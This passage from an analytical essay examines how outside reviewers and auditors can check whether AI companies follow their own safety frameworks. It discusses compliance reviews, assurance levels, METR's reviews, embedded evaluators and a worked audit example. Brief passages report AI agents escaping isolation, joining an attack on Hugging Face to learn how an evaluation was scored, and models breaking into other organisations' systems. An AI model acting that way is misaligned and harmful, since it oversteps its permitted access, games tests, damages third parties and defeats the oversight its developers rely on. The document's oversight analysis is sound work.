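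Many duties in safety frameworks involve no measurement that a second auditor could repeat. OpenAI must judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a risk, and Anthropic must judge whether it has a clear lead over its competitors. Two honest reviewers could disagree about either question. Wang and colleagues' scorers often disagreed even on yes-or-no questions. Paying an auditor to agree with a second reviewer on such judgements would reward the auditor for guessing the reviewer's opinion rather than for being accurate.

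AI systems also change quickly. A textile plant is much the same ten days after an audit, but in that time an AI company may have changed its model, its safeguards or the framework itself. A reviewer who found a discrepancy would need copies of the earlier versions to tell whether the first report was wrong.

The small number of AI companies causes two further problems. Duflo and colleagues could detect bias because they had more than 1,100 pairs of readings, so errors that meant little individually formed a clear pattern. Only about a dozen AI companies publish frameworks, so checking 20% of them would mean two or three checks a year. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors with no other ties to the companies. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants studied, but far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model.

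Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants that filed audits. Even though the regulator had that power, more honest reports had little effect on plants that expected only a mild penalty. An AI company that could ignore an unfavourable audit would have even less reason to change.

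## Independent review of AI companies

Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure and what counted as a pass. A reviewer at an AI company instead has to work from a framework the company wrote, often worded so that several kinds of conduct would comply, and from the records the company agrees to show. Researchers have proposed several ways to do such reviews well, and METR has tried some of them inside AI companies since 2025.

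### Designs for a compliance review

A *compliance review* is an outside party's assessment of whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the danger. A compliance review can find a policy–practice gap, but finding a means–ends gap requires an adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

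A company has six decisions to make about such a review, and Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of it.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal reports and procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and the models |
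| How they judge | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against an extensive list of controls |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for governments and major customers | A public summary, with detailed results for governments and major customers |
| What follows a failure | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
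| When | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. An accounting firm could address this by hiring an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, though it can then be unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

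Organisation charts and board minutes show who was supposed to decide. To learn what actually happened, a reviewer needs approval emails, system logs and conversations with the people who did the work. The choice of evidence and the choice of reviewers also depend on each other, since AI specialists add little if they only read organisation charts.

*Controls* are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a company promises to keep its argument for a model's safety accurate after release, the controls could include two named people who monitor the argument, a procedure for reporting incidents and a quarterly review of new threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these. Controls are much easier to check than the original promise, but the company usually writes them itself or pays someone else to, so it can choose practices it already has. The reviewer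 would also mark the first control as present even if the two named people did no monitoring.

A company that complied only on paper could easily complete the minimalist version. It could pick a quiet month, show the accountants its charts and minutes, announce that a review had taken place, and launch its next model on schedule whatever they found. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a first review, then build up from there. This is a reasonable way to start, but a company's announcement that it had completed a minimalist review would be almost no evidence of real compliance.

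Even the comprehensive version leaves much to the company, which decides in advance which areas are key and may act only on the findings it accepts. The yearly interval also looks too long, since OpenAI went from its first model treated as High in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months of 2026. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a reviewer, so these reviews would at least make them careful when the risk is greatest. A review tied to a release would have some force because it could delay the release, and companies are likely to resist it for the same reason.

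### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

Audits vary widely in thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the result. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception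 by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, but say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

A company with a clean audit today may therefore have fooled its auditors. This is less of a problem for detecting nominal compliance, because a company can comply nominally without deceiving anyone. If it never delays a launch after a bad test result, auditors will be able to see that in ordinary, honest records.

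They also want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them changes. For instance, an audit of a safety filter would no longer count once the company replaced the filter, even if the report was only a week old.

Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and other organisations that might gain work or influence if AI audits became common. But the proposals would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and answer to a body that could revoke their accreditation.

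### Confirming a result and testing it another way

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside testing. In *confirmation*, the tester examines the developer's work by repeating its tests, checking whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. In *robustness* testing, the tester uses its own methods to find out whether the conclusion still holds. The forum adds a third role, in which outsiders lend expertise to the developer's team, but this is closer to consulting than to review.

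xAI's score of 49% on a test with a 50% limit shows the difference. A reviewer who ran the same questions again, with xAI's prompts and scoring rules, would be confirming the result. The forum recommends this particularly for scores close to a threshold. A reviewer who wrote new scenarios to see whether the model lied in them would be testing robustness, and might find a problem that no number of repetitions would reveal.

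Repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical model and a full record of how the developer ran it, which few developers can easily provide. A reviewer who only reads documents learns how a safeguard is meant to work but may miss how it performs under stress. Independent review methods vary in quality, and few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. The forum also describes a system in which developers decide when to involve outsiders and give them only the minimum information necessary.

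More importantly, neither method checks whether the company did what its framework requires. Outsiders could confirm every score even if the company's executives never looked at the results before a launch.

### METR's reviews

METR has mostly worked to confirm AI companies' claims. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

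In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR read drafts with and without redactions and obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Anthropic acknowledged that some points had become clear only because METR asked about them, and that the work had sped up some changes to its practices. This is modest evidence that the review affected what Anthropic did, although it comes from Anthropic itself.

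METR (2026) published its next review on 12 March, covering a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the unredacted text and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions from METR. METR also assessed the redactions, including their extent and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. This helps readers who can't see the redacted passages, because someone outside the company has seen them and can object if the reasons for removing them are poor. But METR published its review a month after the version of the report it first assessed, which is a long delay when people may already be using the model.

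In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of another Anthropic report, on the risks from AI that automates research. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. It also drew on evidence from the previous review, including five passages that the public could not read, and listed the differences between the reviews in an appendix. Keeping both versions is good practice because a single final review would hide any fault that the company had since fixed. In October, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind a risk report but still judged the risk to be low.

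These reviews all began with a case Anthropic had written. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR more direct access to confidential information and more control over what it published than in its earlier work. The report covers the risks from companies' internal use of AI, which outsiders can otherwise barely observe.

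METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident was narrower. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. These findings show what the agents did, but they don't show whether OpenAI's leaders had followed the Preparedness Framework.

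#### The November report on Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 came closer to testing a trigger in a framework. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

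Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In Zvi's post, METR's Ajeya Cotra says that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed this threshold. Her reading is plausible but not certain. If AI accounted for 60% of a doubling in speed, for example, AI would have raised the pace by a factor of only 1.6. But the policy measures progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If progress was already faster by then, METR's doubling would more than meet the policy's test.

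Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, though a poor one to withhold them from a reviewer, and Anthropic did not withhold them from METR. McCandlish also said the company would soon publish its own account of its compliance with its policy.

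### Embedded evaluators

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

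Embedding evaluators in the company fixes an important weakness of ordinary reviews, in which the company decides what to hand over and reviewers can't ask for documents they don't know exist. An embedded evaluator may hear about such documents in conversation with staff. The list of permitted redactions also makes it harder for the company to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing, though the company could stretch the category of privileged information by copying its lawyers into awkward discussions.

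A more basic limit is the number of researchers. The security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred having them to having no one, and suggested treating the arrangement as a pilot and watching whether the number grows as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was more enthusiastic and hoped other AI companies would copy the arrangement.

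METR is separately investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic initially set aside eight weeks for the investigation but allowed METR to take as long as it thought necessary. With a fixed deadline, Anthropic could have limited the investigation by answering METR slowly.

### What staff can tell a reviewer

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported that he wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

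He argues that rules are not enough. OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, which he attributes to a culture of confidence that problems can be solved as they arise. He thinks AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science on whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

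OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses did happen, but the reply doesn't really answer Robinson, because pausing after a breach and then strengthening monitoring would also fit his description of a company that fixes problems as they arise.

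Robinson had inside knowledge of the framework and how it was used, and he gave up his job. Zvi quotes a comment by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, calling Robinson's central criticism correct. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, described him as principled and pragmatic, but that is little evidence of what happened at OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that some online commenters wanted people who leave AI companies to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but it is not obvious which way stock would bias Robinson, because a former employee who still owns shares loses money if his criticism lowers their value.

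"Not careful enough" is a judgement, and it could be true even if OpenAI followed every step of the framework he drafted. His easiest claim to check is that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns. A reviewer could check that against staff records in an afternoon. Testimony is often most useful for identifying which records to examine, so for his other claims, a reviewer should ask him which launches he had in mind, who wanted more time and what happened to the request, then look for the emails.

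Current employees may be much less willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that they may fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement, and that they have a financial interest in the company's success. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, whom press reports described as safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam objected that nobody could tell whether such drastic action was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. Even if it was justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to show a document to an outsider. A company that wants honest interviews should tell staff in writing what they may share with a reviewer, and let the reviewer speak to them privately.

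### Audits by agreement

Legally required audits do not depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of some large online platforms, but California's SB 53 does not require them of AI developers.

The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external audit could be anything from a minimal review to AAL-2, so its value depends almost entirely on whom the companies appoint and what they let the auditor see.

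Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with Congress. According to Zvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised the draft, saying it contains some good provisions but would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it very difficult for the federal government to block a model. If a federal law overrode state rules without requiring audits, companies could face less outside scrutiny than the states might have imposed.

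Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to pressure AI developers into being audited. Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from unaudited developers, and insurers could require an audit before covering a company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a company could look for the most lenient auditor.

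### An audit from start to finish

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield has made this promise in its framework: "Before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, we will operate a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests, and we will re-test it after every material change."

**Agreeing on definitions.** Before anyone knows the score, the reviewer and Larkfield agree on the following definitions. Releasing a model means giving anyone outside the company access to it. The 95% applies on the day of release, to a new set of requests written to an agreed specification. Any change to the filter's software or settings counts as material. An agreement like this would have prevented OpenAI's dispute over what triggered its misalignment safeguards. Larkfield could exploit this step by negotiating a narrow definition, for example one that leaves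 out trial customers, so the reviewer should publish the dated definitions while there is still time to object.

**Sampling the decision logs.** Larkfield changed the filter 240 times during the year. The reviewer checks 40 of these changes, chosen at random, for a dated re-test and finds one for 37. If staff had skipped the re-test after 24 of the 240 changes, a random sample of 40 would include at least one omission about 99% of the time. But if they had skipped only two, the sample would include neither about 69% of the time, so the reviewer also checks every change in the fortnight before the launch. Staff could fill in the log afterwards or leave changes out of it. The reviewer can make this harder by drawing the sample from the software's version history and checking when each log entry was created.

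**Repeating a test.** Larkfield reported that the filter blocked 96% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The reviewer runs the same requests again and also gets 96%, which confirms the result. The filter then blocks only 91% of 1,000 new requests of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.96 × 0.04/1000 + 0.91 × 0.09/1000) ≈ 0.011

so the five-point gap is about 4.6 standard errors, far too large to be chance. Larkfield could try to avoid such a result by giving the reviewer a better filter than the one customers get. The reviewer can guard against this by running some of the requests, with permission, through an ordinary customer account.

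**Interviewing staff.** The reviewer chooses twelve people from the staff list, including two who recently left. One engineer explains the gap. After an early failure, the team used the test requests to improve the filter, then scored it on the same requests. They hadn't intended to cheat, but nobody had thought to write new requests. The reviewer confirms this account by checking the dates of the test files. Managers could spoil the interviews by coaching staff or sending a lawyer to sit in. It helps to interview people privately, and to interview enough of them that nobody can tell who raised a problem.

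**Checking budget and authority.** Under Larkfield's framework, the head of safeguards can stop a release. The reviewer checks that the release software requires her approval and that her bonus does not depend on meeting launch dates. The reviewer also finds that she asked for six engineers and received two, which probably explains the missing re-tests. A company could pass this check by giving the power to someone who would never use it, so the reviewer also asks when she last stopped a release.

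**Looking for a changed decision.** Larkfield planned to launch on 3 March, but the filter scored 92% on 24 February, and the company postponed the launch to 12 March while engineers worked on it. A company could stage such a delay by announcing an unrealistically early date, or blame the filter when it was really short of computers. To rule out both, the reviewer checks customer contracts and computing reservations made before 24 February. All of them were based on a 3 March launch.

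The published report lists the three missing re-tests, the 91% score and Larkfield's response to each. Under the agreed reading, Larkfield broke its promise on the day of release, even though it had taken the promise seriously enough to delay the launch by nine days. The report records both facts, because a plain "pass" or "fail" would leave out part of this. Larkfield might press for the phrase "substantially compliant" and redact the numbers. The reviewer can limit that by settling the report's format in advance, letting the company correct facts but not conclusions, and stating what kind of information each redaction removed.

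### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks by reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. The theft of an AI model's weights could do far more damage.

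But most of the Larkfield audit did not require such sensitive material. The reviewer read logs, contracts and test results, and never had to copy the model. For dangerous material, a company can provide a supervised reading room, record every file the reviewer opens and divide the work so that no single reviewer sees everything. Banks and defence contractors already let outsiders inspect secrets under similar rules. The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep the public report short than to exclude the reviewer.

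An independent review would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Google but could be a serious one for a small developer, since some of the work takes as long at a company of 50 people as at one of 5,000. It makes sense to require less of developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, as the assurance levels do. A company can also save money by having an internal team look for problems first and appointing one person to handle the reviewer's requests. A postponed launch may cost the company more than the review itself. But if the review finds that a safeguard does not work, the company's own framework may already require the delay.

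### Capture and hollow standards

A reviewer who depends on the company may go easy on it. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. METR takes no fee, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it needs access to do this work, and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew that access. Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also come to see things as the company does.

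*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, objects to METR's personal ties. Citing the *New York Post*, it reports that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and that several METR staff have links to effective altruism, a movement from which Anthropic also drew some of its early staff. The article is hostile and offers no example of METR softening a finding. Shared beliefs could also make a reviewer more alarmed about AI rather than more lenient, and METR's November report was inconvenient for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Still, the public is entitled to know about such ties because it has to trust METR's word about redacted passages. Rotating the reviewers and paying them from a common fund would help more than disclosure,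 but both require more than one organisation able to do the job.

Hollow standards are harder to fix. If Larkfield had promised only to "apply appropriate filtering", the reviewer could have found a filter, called it appropriate and reported that the company had complied. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that is too vague to judge. If the list were public, a company would have some reason to shorten it before the next review. Reviewers assessing adequacy could then ask whether 95% was a sensible figure and whether blocking requests does much to prevent an attack.

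Zvi has the same doubt about rules in general as about risk reports, and thinks they can't work without a strong safety culture. He is probably right about any single check, but a determined cheat at Larkfield would have had to falsify the version history, test files, staffing requests and customer contracts consistently, and rely on twelve people, two of whom had left the company, to keep quiet.
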